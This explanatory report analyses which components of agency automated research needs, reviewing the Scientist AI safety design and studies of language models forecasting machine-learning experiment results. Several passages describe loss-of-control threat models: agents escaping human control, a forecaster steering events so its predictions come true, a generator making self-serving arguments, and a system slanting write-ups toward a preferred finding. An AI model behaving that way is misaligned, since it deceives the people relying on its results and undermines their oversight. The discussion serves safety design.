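# Which parts of agency automated research needs: intelligence, affordances, goals and memory

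## The stages of research and the parts of agency

Automated research is the use of machines to carry out one step or all of a scientific investigation. It predates today's language models. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), the Robot Scientist programme automated the full cycle of hypothesis, experiment and interpretation in yeast genomics in 2004, and its successor Adam became the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own. Adam included a freezer, three incubators and three robotic arms, and according to *Representation of research hypotheses* it could start about 1,000 new experiments a day. Many newer systems have no robotic arms and use a language model to propose ideas and reason. They often study machine learning, where an experiment is a program that needs only a computer to run.

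Research clearly requires understanding. Whether an automated system must also be able to act, pursue a goal or remember earlier work may well depend on whether it is searching the literature or running an experiment.

### Five stages and a loop

Literature search means finding, reading and summarising previous work. Hypothesis generation means proposing an explanation or idea that could turn out to be false. Choice of experiment means deciding which of many possible tests is worth the time and money. Execution means running the chosen test, for example by running code or moving liquids between tubes. Interpretation means working out what the results imply for the hypothesis, including whether the test itself went wrong.

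The last four are almost exactly Adam's cycle. The Robot Scientist did not need to search the literature because, as *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* explains, it generated its hypotheses from background knowledge and models it already had. Recent surveys divide research into more stages. Ding and colleagues count ten, including writing and reviewing, and *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts eight, the last of which turns the paper into posters, slides and videos. The five stages above are what it takes to get an answer, and the extra ones are for publishing it.

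The stages form a loop, since an interpretation usually changes the hypothesis and so calls for another experiment, though real projects are less orderly than that. The University of California Museum of Paleontology (2012), in its teaching material on how science works, contrasts the textbook's straight line of steps with a real process that keeps returning to earlier steps. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, traced eight projects in detail and found no fixed order among the steps. One of the eight set out to make a model turn tables of data into sentences after seeing only a few hundred examples. The researchers learned from their first results that so few examples were enough to teach a model to copy words from a table, but not to write fluently. They went back to the literature, and then reread a paper they had had since the start, now with a different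 problem in mind. Rereading it led them to their final idea, a switch between an already trained language model and a copying mechanism.

Accounts like this depend on what researchers remember of their own reasons. Saved code is a more impartial record. In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify research decisions in the saved version histories behind papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They counted 13,271 decisions across 599 projects. The projects' researchers had later replaced 12.1% of these decisions and dropped another 11.5% without replacing them. The true share of false starts is probably higher, because ideas abandoned before any code is saved leave no trace. The sample is also selective, since only about 4% of the papers had a history rich enough to use.

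### A running example: learning-rate warmup

A single small question can make the stages concrete: does warming up the learning rate help a small language model train?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, over thousands of small steps, so that the words that really come next get higher probabilities. The loss measures how badly the model still predicts. At each step the weights change by

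Δw = ηu

where u is an update that the training program computes from the data and η, the learning rate, sets how far to go. Warmup means starting with a small η and raising it, usually in a straight line, to its peak value over the first W steps, so that η = η_peak × t/W at step t.

For this question, literature search means finding the papers on warmup and noting which models, learning rates and training lengths each one covers. Hypothesis generation means proposing why warmup might help, for instance that without it the first updates are too large and do lasting damage. Choosing the experiment means deciding how many training runs to do, at which peak learning rates, and for how long. Execution means editing the training script, launching the runs and restarting the ones that crash. Interpretation means deciding whether a gap between two loss curves comes from warmup, from chance or from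 stopping too soon.

Existing papers explain much of why learning rate warmup helps. In *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training*, Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024) trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 language model with and without warmup. Without it, the model learned faster at first, then fell behind and never caught up. According to the experiments in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024), warmup mainly helps by letting the network tolerate larger learning rates. *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi, 2025) gives a theoretical reason. Early in training, while the loss is high, the loss surface curves sharply, so a safe step has to be short.

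The newest evidence suggests that the answer depends on the peak rate. In *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) varied the peak rate and the length of warmup together in models of 60 to 350 million parameters. At low peak rates, little or no warmup could be enough. Their best runs used high peak rates and spent between 23% and 39% of training warming up. They also found two stable runs in which the one with the longer warmup was behind early and ahead later, so an early comparison would have favored the wrong run.

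### Models, agents and scaffolds

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To make it do anything else, someone has to connect it to other software. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, define agents as things that perform actions, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt what they do next. An agent built on a language model is then the model plus a harness, more often called a scaffold. The harness is ordinary code that writes the model's prompts, calls tools for it, tracks the state of the work and determines when to query the model again.

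Autoresearch, a small program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, shows how little this can take. As Tan describes in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, an agent changes a training script and trains the small language model it defines for five minutes. The agent keeps the change if the score improves and drops it otherwise, then tries another, running about 100 experiments a night. In Karpathy's chart of 83 such experiments, the agent kept 15 changes, including "add 5% warmup", so AI systems already work on the running example. Given the reversal that Topollai and Choromanska found, the agent's result is good evidence about five-minute runs but weaker evidence about long ones.

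Other researchers have since adapted the script. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) let agents change the adapted version, including its learning-rate schedule, and scored the results in validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it has not seen. A lower score is better.

In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. This matters for agency because training a model to earn reward may lead it to favour certain outcomes, a pressure that is absent when a model is trained only to predict text.

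The word "agent" is too imprecise to describe what automated research needs. Gardner and Baulin (2025) point out in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* that researchers have never agreed on a definition, and that broad formal definitions tend to include thermostats and even soap bubbles. Asking whether a literature search "needs an agent" can therefore easily become an argument about words. It is more useful to split research agency, the capacity to carry a research question from start to finish, into parts that a system can have in varying amounts.

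### Intelligence, affordances, goals and memory

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues divided agency into intelligence, affordances and goals when they proposed Scientist AI, a design for a system that explains and predicts without goals of its own. This report adds memory as a fourth part.

Intelligence, in the sense of world-modelling, is the ability to learn how things work, to reason from that knowledge and to predict what would happen. A cook who knows that the soufflé will sink if someone opens the oven door has it, whether or not there is an oven in the room. For a research example, take the simplified model of training that Topollai and Choromanska used to explain their results. In each direction in which the weights can move, one step multiplies the remaining loss by

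(1 − ηh)²

where h is the curvature in that direction. If ηh is near 1, a single step removes nearly all the error. If it is just under 2 the error hardly shrinks, and above 2 it grows. At a high peak rate the steepest directions sit close to 2, so error lingers there. A slow warmup passes through the middle of the range on its way up and clears that error out, at the price of slower progress in the flat directions. Someone who understands this can predict that a longer warmup will start worse and finish better, and can do so before running anything.

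Affordances are the actions open to a system. The cook can use the oven and knives and phone the fishmonger. Adam could act through its robotic arms. The AI Scientist is a system that goes from research idea to finished manuscript. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that the system's builders connected the language model to the web and to Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, so that it could discard ideas too close to published work. Without that connection, it would have had to judge novelty from what it had learned in training.

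A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in the world to another and chooses outputs that favour that outcome. A surveyor and an estate agent may know the same house equally well, but the estate agent chooses words that will help sell it. The autoresearch agent is goal-directed in a narrow way, since it keeps the edits that lower the loss and discards the rest. A system that preferred the finding "warmup works" and wrote up its results to suit would also be goal-directed, but this would make it a worse scientist. A persistent goal stays in force across many steps, wherever it is stored. In autoresearch, the goal is stored outside the model, in a text file of instructions that a person writes beforehand.

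Memory is information carried from one step or session to the next. It can be stored outside the agent, as in a shopping list. After each experiment, The AI Scientist is prompted to take notes in the style of a laboratory journal, which it can use to plan the next experiment and write the paper. Memory deserves separate treatment because research takes a long time. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) points out that projects run for days to months, so an agent has to retain earlier decisions and findings between sessions.

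### The removal test

Engineers find out what a component contributes by running an ablation, in which they remove it, keep the rest fixed and see what changes. The warmup comparison by Kosson and colleagues is a careful ablation, because they built the schedule so that the peak rate and the final slowdown stayed the same whatever the length of the warmup. The same test works on the parts of agency. A stage of research needs a component if removing it, with the rest held fixed, makes the work fail or come out much worse.

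People easily confuse three questions about each stage of research. The first is whether the stage needs a given component of agency. The second is whether the AI model itself must supply that component, or whether a person, a scaffold or a scoring program could. The third is how much slower or worse the work becomes if something other than the model supplies it.

Warmup shows how the answers can differ. At high peak learning rates, training needs something to restrain the early updates, and runs without any restraint can fail outright. The learning-rate schedule does not have to provide that restraint. Kosson and colleagues greatly reduced the need for warmup, and in some set-ups removed it, by changing the optimizer, the rule that turns data into updates. Topollai and Choromanska found that the shortest warmup that prevents failure is often far shorter than the one that gives the lowest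 loss, so a substitute that prevents failure can still give worse results.

Executing the warmup experiment requires an affordance, because something must start the training runs. The model doesn't need to have that affordance itself; it could write the script and leave a person to start the runs. But Autoresearch gets through about 12 runs an hour, so to keep up, a person would have to launch one about every five minutes, day and night. The preference for lower loss is even easier to move out of the model, since a line of ordinary code can compare two numbers and keep the smaller.

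Existing systems rely a good deal on human input. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working systems and found disclosed human involvement at one or more points in 21 of them. Their survey also records separately who picks the problem or the next action, who judges whether a result is valid, and whether the system runs experiments without approval at each step. These distinctions are worth keeping, because a test that doesn't account for a person choosing the topic will credit the model with that person's judgement.

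The removal test has its own weaknesses. Two components may substitute for each other. A system that has lost its notes can sometimes rerun the old experiment, and one that cannot rerun the experiment can look it up in its notes, so removing either component does little harm but removing both makes the system fail. It is also hard to remove one component without affecting the others, because a model without its notes has less to reason from and will seem less intelligent. Finally, the result holds only for the conditions tested. Removing learning-rate warmup can make almost no difference when the peak learning rate is low, and removing memory may make just as little difference in a five-minute task.

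## The Scientist AI account of agency and research

The proposal to split agency into parts came from a worry about safety. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argued that AI agents much more capable than people could escape human control, and asked whether a system could be just as intelligent without being an agent. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, launched a non-profit called LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build such a system. Bengio and colleagues chose science as one of its main uses. If they are right, an AI could help with most parts of research while having no goals of its own.

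### The three pillars

Bengio and colleagues describe three "pillars of agency", each a matter of degree, and credit earlier frameworks by the AI researcher David Krueger and the physicist Max Tegmark.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate affordances with the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed. They treat such a person's affordances as zero, because however intelligent the person is, they cannot act on the world. This is slightly too simple, since many locked-in patients can still move their eyes, and at least one has dictated a book by blinking. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about machines when they note that an AI confined to a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the outside, can still affect the world through the people who read its output.

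Bengio and colleagues define goal-directedness as the breaking of a symmetry, in which an agent favours one of two outcomes that start out on an equal footing. For example, a chess program that knows the rules and can foresee where each move leads could use that knowledge to win, or to lose as fast as possible. The knowledge gives it no reason to prefer either outcome, so its goal is an extra, arbitrary choice of winning over losing.

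Their other example is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes. Suppose one looks at the settings of a training run and gives a probability q that the run will fail. Under the usual training rule, log likelihood, the penalty is −log q if the run fails and −log(1 − q) if it doesn't. If a fraction p of such runs fail, the average penalty is lowest at q = p, so the classifier learns to report the true rate. Now count every failure twice. The average penalty becomes

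−2p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

and its lowest point moves to

q = 2p / (1 + p)

For runs that fail half the time, the classifier now reports a 67% chance of failure. The increase comes from the weight someone chose, not from the data. Bengio and colleagues count this as a preference, though it fits their definition only loosely. The classifier now assigns failure a higher probability, which is different from preferring that more runs fail. The difference becomes smaller once people act on the forecast, for example by cancelling runs.

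By the same definition, a language model that has only learned to predict human text is not goal-directed. It can become goal-directed through reinforcement learning or through a scaffold that writes a goal into the prompt. With a goal in the prompt, the model produces what a person with that goal would probably have written.

Bengio and colleagues also include the efficient use of memory in their definition of intelligence. They claim that an AI needs all three pillars to be dangerous in the way they fear, so removing one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. For safety, they restrict two. The Scientist AI is meant to have no goals, and its only actions are answers to questions. Whether an AI with these restrictions can still do research is a separate question.

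### Where memory belongs

Bengio and colleagues list memory under intelligence and say that a more intelligent agent has more of it. They also say that holding a goal requires a persistent state to keep track of which outcome the agent chose. For example, a chess program that didn't retain its goal between moves could not deliberately play to win or to lose.

This is why they bar the Scientist AI from carrying memory from one query to the next. Every query goes to a fresh copy, and the same question asked twice gets the same answer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical treatment of the design, includes this rule in its definition of the Scientist AI's central component.

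The Scientist AI design keeps the general knowledge stored in the weights but removes the running record of the system's work, and the system is still supposed to be highly intelligent. A research project depends on that record. A system may know a great deal about optimizers, but if it has no record of the run that crashed this morning, it may well suggest the same run this afternoon.

The record can be kept elsewhere. In the 2026 paper, a query's context can include a history of earlier queries, and new observations can be added to a larger dataset for the next round of training. Three pillars may be enough to describe what makes an AI dangerous, but a description of research needs memory as a separate category. Looking something up is an action, so the record could be classed as an affordance, but an empty notebook allows the same action as a full one, and only the contents prevent the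 crashed run from being repeated.

### A world model, an inference machine and people

The 2025 design has two components. A world model generates causal theories that would explain the data. An inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories.

The weights in the average come from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. After data D, a theory T has a weight proportional to

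P(D | T) × 2^(−L(T))

where L(T) is the number of bits it takes to write the theory down. A theory gains weight if it made the data likely, and loses half its weight for every extra bit. The probability of an answer Y to a question X is then

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

summed over all the theories.

Warmup gives a worked example, with invented numbers. One theory is that warmup lets a network tolerate larger learning rates. A rival theory is that it only corrects a quirk in the optimizer's first few updates. Say the tolerance theory takes two more bits to state, so it starts with a quarter of the weight of the quirk theory, but makes the results of past runs eight times as likely. It ends up twice as probable, at 2/3 against 1/3. Will the next run fail if it has a high peak rate and no warmup? If the chance is 90% under the tolerance theory and 30% under the quirk theory, the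 inference machine answers

2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7

Ordinary training often lets a network settle on one of several explanations that fit the data equally well, and it can then be confidently wrong. Averaging over the explanations takes the others into account. Bengio and colleagues value this mainly for safety, because if only one of two good explanations implies that an action is harmful, the averaged prediction still gives harm some probability.

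They also expect that separating the world model from the inference machine will reduce the amount of real data needed. The rules of Go fit on a page, while playing Go well takes a large neural network. Similarly, a compact world model could generate unlimited practice examples for the inference machine, and real observations would only be needed to determine the theories.

The sum runs over too many theories to compute exactly, so a neural network has to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues propose GFlowNets, networks that learn to sample objects in proportion to a score. Researchers had already used GFlowNets to sample causal models, but only for short theories in narrow fields and with networks much smaller than today's leading models.

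In this account, science is a cycle of forming competing theories from data, running an experiment to help tell them apart, and adding the results to the data. The AI weighs the theories and, with an added experiment generator, suggests informative experiments, which people then carry out or simulate. Bengio and colleagues conclude that scientific research may not need agentic AI, and cite protein-structure prediction as progress made without it.

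The cycle as a whole still has every part of research agency. People supply most of the affordances, and the growing dataset is the memory. The goal, reducing uncertainty about a particular set of theories, comes from whoever chose the subject and built the generator. So the argument is that the model need not supply these parts, which is a weaker claim than that research can do without them. It also leaves open how much of a burden it is to hand them over to people. Having a person run each experiment is a small burden when an experiment takes a month, but a large one in a fast loop like autoresearch's.

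### Tagged sources and a neutral estimator

LawZero has since reworked the design around a component called the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor takes the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns 0.05.

The Predictor learns from data in which every record is tagged. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems are tagged as factual observations. Almost everything else is tagged as a communication act, with a note of who said it, where and when. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of Ptolemy, whose claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth is false, although it is true that he wrote it. If the internet filled up with pages saying that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would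 learn to say the same, whereas the Predictor would mostly learn about the people who write such pages.

The distinction between factual observations and communication acts suits science well. The loss logged during a training run is a factual observation. A paper's claim that warmup lowers the final loss is a communication act, and the Predictor has to estimate whether it is true. In training, Bengio and colleagues require the truth of a claim to be among the possible explanations for why someone asserted it. The same dataset can then include two papers that contradict each other without either record being wrong, because each records only what a paper claimed.

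The 2026 paper sets out what a tagged dataset must look like but gives no algorithm for producing one. Some scientific records are hard to classify. For example, a table of results in a published paper reports measurements, but it is also the researchers' claim about what they measured.

The other change separates proposing hypotheses from judging them. Fornasiere and colleagues describe a generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator, which assigns the probabilities. (The mathematical paper calls them the Explainer and the Predictor.) Only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator can produce misleading or self-serving arguments, because the estimator evaluates them before they are used. Computer scientists have long used the same arrangement in proof systems, where a limited but reliable verifier checks the work of a powerful prover that need not be trusted.

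This is attractive for research because one system can propose wild hypotheses and judge them soberly. It doesn't help with a hypothesis that the generator never proposes. It also blurs the line between two of the pillars. Fornasiere and colleagues say that the estimator alone lacks many of the affordances of scientific inquiry, including generating hypotheses and coming up with good questions. In that usage, choosing what to say is a kind of action, even if it changes nothing outside the computer.

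### Training without consequences

A forecaster who can influence events can be right simply by making the forecast come true. In LawZero's example, a Brazilian footballer predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. Training that rewarded an AI when its forecasts came true after their release could teach it to do the same.

LawZero requires consequence invariance, meaning that no training signal may depend on the effects of the Predictor's answers. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and its developers may not even choose between two versions of the Predictor based on what happened when people used them. This rule excludes ordinary reinforcement learning from real-world outcomes. When asked, the Predictor can still forecast the effects of publishing an answer.

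The mathematical version returns to the idea of a goal as a broken symmetry. A predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same under every swap of possible futures that share the same past and were equally probable to begin with.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a point that moves left or right along a number line, starting at 0. Publishing a higher probability of "right" makes a step to the right more likely. To steer the point towards +5, a predictor would have to lean towards "right" whenever the point was below 5 and towards "left" whenever it was above. Let b(z) be the amount by which the forecast of "right" at position z exceeds one half. Left and right are interchangeable here, so an invariant predictor must satisfy

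b(−z) = −b(z)

A predictor steering towards +5 would lean right at both 3 and −3, which violates the condition. Steering towards 0 satisfies it, because 0 is its own mirror image. The condition therefore rules out many goals but not all, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also applies the condition to the training process rather than to every partly trained network, since a network can break the symmetry through ordinary mistakes.

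The restriction is a drawback in research because a Predictor cannot be trained as the research proceeds by rewarding it for suggestions that worked. Experimental results can instead be included in the context of a later query or added to the dataset for the next training run.

### Who acts, and who wants to know

A competitive AI would arguably have to search, run code, ask questions and adapt to what it finds. Bengio and colleagues say in the 2026 paper that the scaffold or people can do all of this instead of the Predictor. The scaffold may query databases and run simulations, provided that new documents get their source tags first and the results reach the Predictor only as context. As a guardrail, the scaffold also uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of a specified harm compared with staying silent, and withholds the answer if the increase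 is too large.

The Scientist AI account requires the scaffold to make its choices by explicit rules that people can audit. A rule such as "keep the change if the loss falls" is easy to audit. But the account also allows a scaffold to call an untrusted AI agent and check its proposals with the guardrail, in which case much of the reasoning behind a proposal may be as hard to inspect as before. The account acknowledges that the whole system may be agentic even if the Predictor is not, and leaves the design of such a system to later work.

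Fornasiere and colleagues say more bluntly that the Scientist AI neither performs experiments nor desires new understanding beyond what it can deduce from past data. They write that if two theories fit the evidence equally well, it averages them and has no drive to settle the question by intervening in the world, and that users have no way to give it such a drive.

In the warmup example, this means the answer stays at 70% until someone supplies new data. A single run would raise the probability of the tolerance theory from 67% to 86% if it failed, and lower it to 22% if it succeeded. The Predictor could help work out both figures in advance. But something else has to do the rest, which is a large part of a researcher's daily work: raise the question, decide that the answer is worth a run, start the run, notice if it crashes for an unrelated reason, and judge when to stop.

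The remark also seems to conflict with the 2025 research cycle, in which an experiment generator looks for tests that would reduce uncertainty. The two are compatible only if the goal of gaining knowledge belongs to the people and code around the Predictor. A project can run that way, but somebody has to specify that goal precisely enough for the code to act on it.

### What has been proved and what has been built

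Much of the case is argument, including the claims that dangerous agency needs all three pillars and that science can proceed without agentic AI. The argued part also includes the expectation that the Predictor will learn to treat "X is true" as a statement about the world, even in subjects where nearly all the data are things people said.

The 2026 paper does contain proofs. One shows that the ideal Bayesian answer, the one the Predictor is supposed to approach, is consequence-invariant. The main safety theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a set limit despite the guardrail:

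P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group of untrained Predictors with similar loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 critical messages to each of 100 users for such harm to occur. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. They also say that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. The theorem would guarantee nothing if C turned out to be large enough.

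The theorem covers a single Predictor. It leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and agentic scaffolds built on the Predictor, so it would not establish that an automated laboratory using the Predictor was safe. It also does not cover whether such a laboratory would do good science.

Testing is at an earlier stage. Beyond the small-scale work on sampling causal models, empirical testing of the source tagging and the Predictor's caution is listed as future work in the 2026 paper. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components at scale. Canada and Germany have since committed 300 million Canadian dollars to the next phase, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said researchers were still building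 the system.

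## Predicting results without running the experiment

Forecasting the result of an experiment takes intelligence and little else. The forecaster reads a description of the proposed experiment and answers with a number. It has no tools to run the experiment and no stake in the result. LawZero's Predictor would have to be good at this, and the skill is useful to any researcher with more ideas than computer time to test them.

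Earlier studies asked language models to predict the results of experiments in neuroscience and social science. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that the social-science forecasts agreed fairly well with the measured effects but overstated their size. In late 2026, several groups tested how well models can forecast the results of machine-learning experiments.

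### The task and how to score it

Wang and colleagues gave the model a description of a training program, its current score and a proposed change written as code or settings, such as lengthening the warmup from 5% to 20% of training. Sometimes they also gave it records of past experiments. The prompt forbade tools and web searches, and the model returned its best estimate of the gain.

Many results are easy to guess, so forecasts should be compared with simple baselines. One baseline repeats the last score, and another predicts the usual result for the task. If a run is partly complete, a third can fit a curve to the scores so far and extend it. A nearest-neighbour baseline finds the most similar past experiments and copies their results.

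These crude methods can be hard to beat. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the scores of programs written for machine-learning contests. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large general-purpose model, came within 5% of the true score for 19% of the programs. Guessing the usual score for each contest came that close for 55%.

Researchers who only want to know which experiment to run first can score the ranking. Spearman's correlation compares the predicted order of n experiments with the true order:

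ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an experiment's two ranks. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random ones average 0. With four experiments, swapping two neighbours gives 0.8.

If the size of the result matters, a scaled error is more useful. It divides the forecaster's error by the error of a naive forecast, which puts losses, rewards and accuracies on one scale. Suppose the loss stands at 3.5 and ends at 3.0. Repeating the last value is wrong by 0.5. A forecast of 3.1 is wrong by 0.1, so its scaled error is 0.2. Subtracting that from 1 gives a skill score of 0.8. (*TasteVal* (2026), a test of research judgement, also uses a scaled error, with the last score and the best score so far as baselines.)

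### Forecasting untried changes

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), the forecasters had no past experiments to learn from. Three models proposed 288 changes to working programs for eight small contests. Half were meant to improve the score, and half were meant to look reasonable but make it worse. The models then implemented their own proposals. Five models forecast the results. Bansal and colleagues removed failed runs and unusable answers, which left 269 changes.

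The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, had an R² of 0.49, meaning its forecasts accounted for about half of the variation in the results. The worst, Kimi K3, had an R² of 0.13. Opus 5.5 predicted the right direction for 82% of the changes and Kimi K3 for 69%. Based on the success rates Bansal and colleagues report, about 43% of the changes improved the score, so a forecaster that always answered "worse" would have been right about 57% of the time. Both models beat that, Kimi K3 by a modest margin.

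Accuracy also depended heavily on the task. Opus 5.5's forecasts had an R² of 0.94 for spotting toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. In one dog-breed experiment, GPT-6 Astra proposed much stronger regularization, a penalty on large weights, expecting it to lower the score. Opus 5.5 forecast a drop of 1.29 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.00.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate how much a change will matter. They fitted a line to predicted changes against actual ones, and its slope was only 0.61 even for Opus 5.5. This seems too harsh. A forecaster with incomplete information should make less extreme forecasts than the results turn out to be, and an ideal one with an R² of 0.49 would have a slope of 0.49. It is more useful to ask how large the actual change was, on average, for each unit of predicted change:

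R² / slope = 0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.8

When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one standard deviation, the real change averaged about 0.8 standard deviations. By this measure, it and the other four models slightly overestimated the size of changes.

Wang and colleagues measured how much records of past experiments help a model predict the results of new ones. They collected 2,653 records from nine research environments, which together had used about 172,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. In five of the environments, they gave Claude Opus 5 records of earlier experiments from the same environment. The average rank correlation between its predictions and the actual results of new experiments rose from 0.51 to 0.77. It also beat two statistical methods given the same records.

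Records from other environments helped less. Across five environments for training small language models, they raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73, and in two of the five the improvement was within the margin of error. But the model used these records far better than a nearest-neighbour method did. One proposed change was a variant of the Muon optimizer. Similar changes had mostly helped in other environments, so the nearest-neighbour method predicted a gain of 0.018 bits per byte. However, this environment's training program already used Muon, and the variant made the score worse by 0.036. Opus 5, without any records, had predicted that the score would worsen by 0.035.

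Wang and colleagues also compared 13 language models in one environment. The correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the worst model with records beat the best model without them. Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest improved its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting raised it to 0.89. Reasoning seems to matter more when there is nothing to look up. In tests by Bansal and colleagues, reasoning raised Opus 5.5's R² from 0.35 to 0.49.

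The records count as memory, one of the parts of agency. Wang and colleagues put them in the prompt, so the model did not have to collect or keep them. Good forecasting may therefore depend on memory, but the forecaster doesn't need any of its own.

### Forecasting runs already under way

Researchers often watch the start of a training run and stop it if it looks hopeless. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested whether language models can also judge a run from its start. They showed 11 models the first fifth of the curves from 682 real training runs, along with each run's settings, description and code, and asked them to predict the rest.

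On smooth loss curves, GPT-5.6 Sol had a skill score of 0.66, where 0 means no better than repeating the last value. A curve fitter with no information about the experiment scored 0.62. The language model's understanding added little because most of a smooth curve can be predicted from its early part.

It added more on the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, where Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 and the best curve fitter 0.13. About a third of that lead came from the description and code, which also cut Opus 5's error by about a third on runs whose visible part was mostly warmup. During warmup a curve can be flat because the learning rate is still low, and a forecaster given only the curve may mistake this for a run that has stopped learning.

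Zhao and colleagues then trained 72 small models themselves. In half of them, a code change froze some of the weights, but only after the part of the run that the forecasters could see. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 picked the better run in all 36 pairs, while choosing whichever run was ahead at the time was right in 46%. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the actual increase was 0.116. This is impressive, but all 36 pairs tested the same code change under six combinations of settings, so the result is closer to one correct prediction than to 36 independent ones.

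The forecasts were much worse in other cases. On runs that hobbyists and other outside users had posted online, often with sparse logs, Opus 5's skill fell to 0.31. Runs about to fail were harder still: shortly before a failure, the best models ranked a failing run as riskier than a healthy one about three times in four, but they caught fewer than half of the failures when allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs. No forecaster could predict the progress of a single AI research agent better than by repeating its latest score.

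Zhao and colleagues also ran something close to a removal test on affordances by letting two models open files, run Python and, in one version, search the literature. This cost 2 to 18 times as much as a single answer and changed the skill score by at most 0.11. But adding the complete curves of three related runs to the prompt cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 39%. For this task, then, the model needs information more than the ability to act.

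### Screening twenty candidates

Suppose a researcher has 20 possible changes to a training script, and 4 of them would help. That is close to the share of changes that the autoresearch agent kept in Karpathy's chart. A forecaster correctly predicts whether a change will help 80% of the time, for good and bad ideas alike, and the researcher runs only the changes that the forecaster predicts will help.

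On average, the forecaster approves 3.2 of the 4 good ideas and 3.2 of the 16 bad ones, so the researcher runs 6.4 experiments instead of 20 and misses 0.8 good ideas. The table also shows the results if half of the ideas are good, or if the forecaster is only as accurate as Kimi K3.

| Good ideas among the 20 | Accuracy | Runs made | Runs saved | Good ideas lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 6.4 | 13.6 | 0.8 |
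| 10 | 80% | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 4 | 69% | 7.7 | 12.3 | 1.2 |

Wang and colleagues put the cost of a typical experiment at about $127 and the cost of forecasting 16 of them at $6.30. At those prices, screening all 20 ideas costs about $8 and saves about $1,700 in the first case.

Accuracy alone can be misleading. With 4 good ideas in 20, a forecaster that always answers "no" is also right 80% of the time, but it rejects every good idea. Accuracy also doesn't show which good ideas are rejected. Bansal and colleagues found that models predict the direction of large changes more reliably, so the rejected ideas will tend to be minor ones, though the dog-breed example shows that a large improvement can be rejected too.

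A researcher with a fixed budget can rank the ideas and run only the top few. Wang and colleagues tried this with 3 runs for every 16 candidates. In one environment, three random picks fell short of the best candidate by 0.0132 bits per byte on average. Picks by Opus 5 fell short by 0.0028 without records and 0.0007 with them. Repeating a training run with different random seeds moves the score by about 0.0054, so even the shortfall without records was within the noise.

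Ko and colleagues built screening into a working agent. At each step, a language model writes four candidate programs. A second, much smaller model, MLE-World, predicts what each would print when run, including error messages and the final score. The agent uses these predictions to choose or write one program to run. Over 17 contests, the agent without screening reached the 45th percentile of the leaderboard on average. With screening, it reached between the 47th and the 52nd, depending on how it used the predictions, though the smallest of these gains could be chance. When the agent also trusted confident predictions instead of checking them, it spent 30–40% less time on real runs, with roughly the same results.

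MLE-World predicted the printed output correctly for 78% of new programs, against 41% for the best of the larger models. It caught all syntax errors, which are visible in the code, and was worst at predicting which programs would run out of time. Its accuracy fell to 53% on contests absent from its training data.

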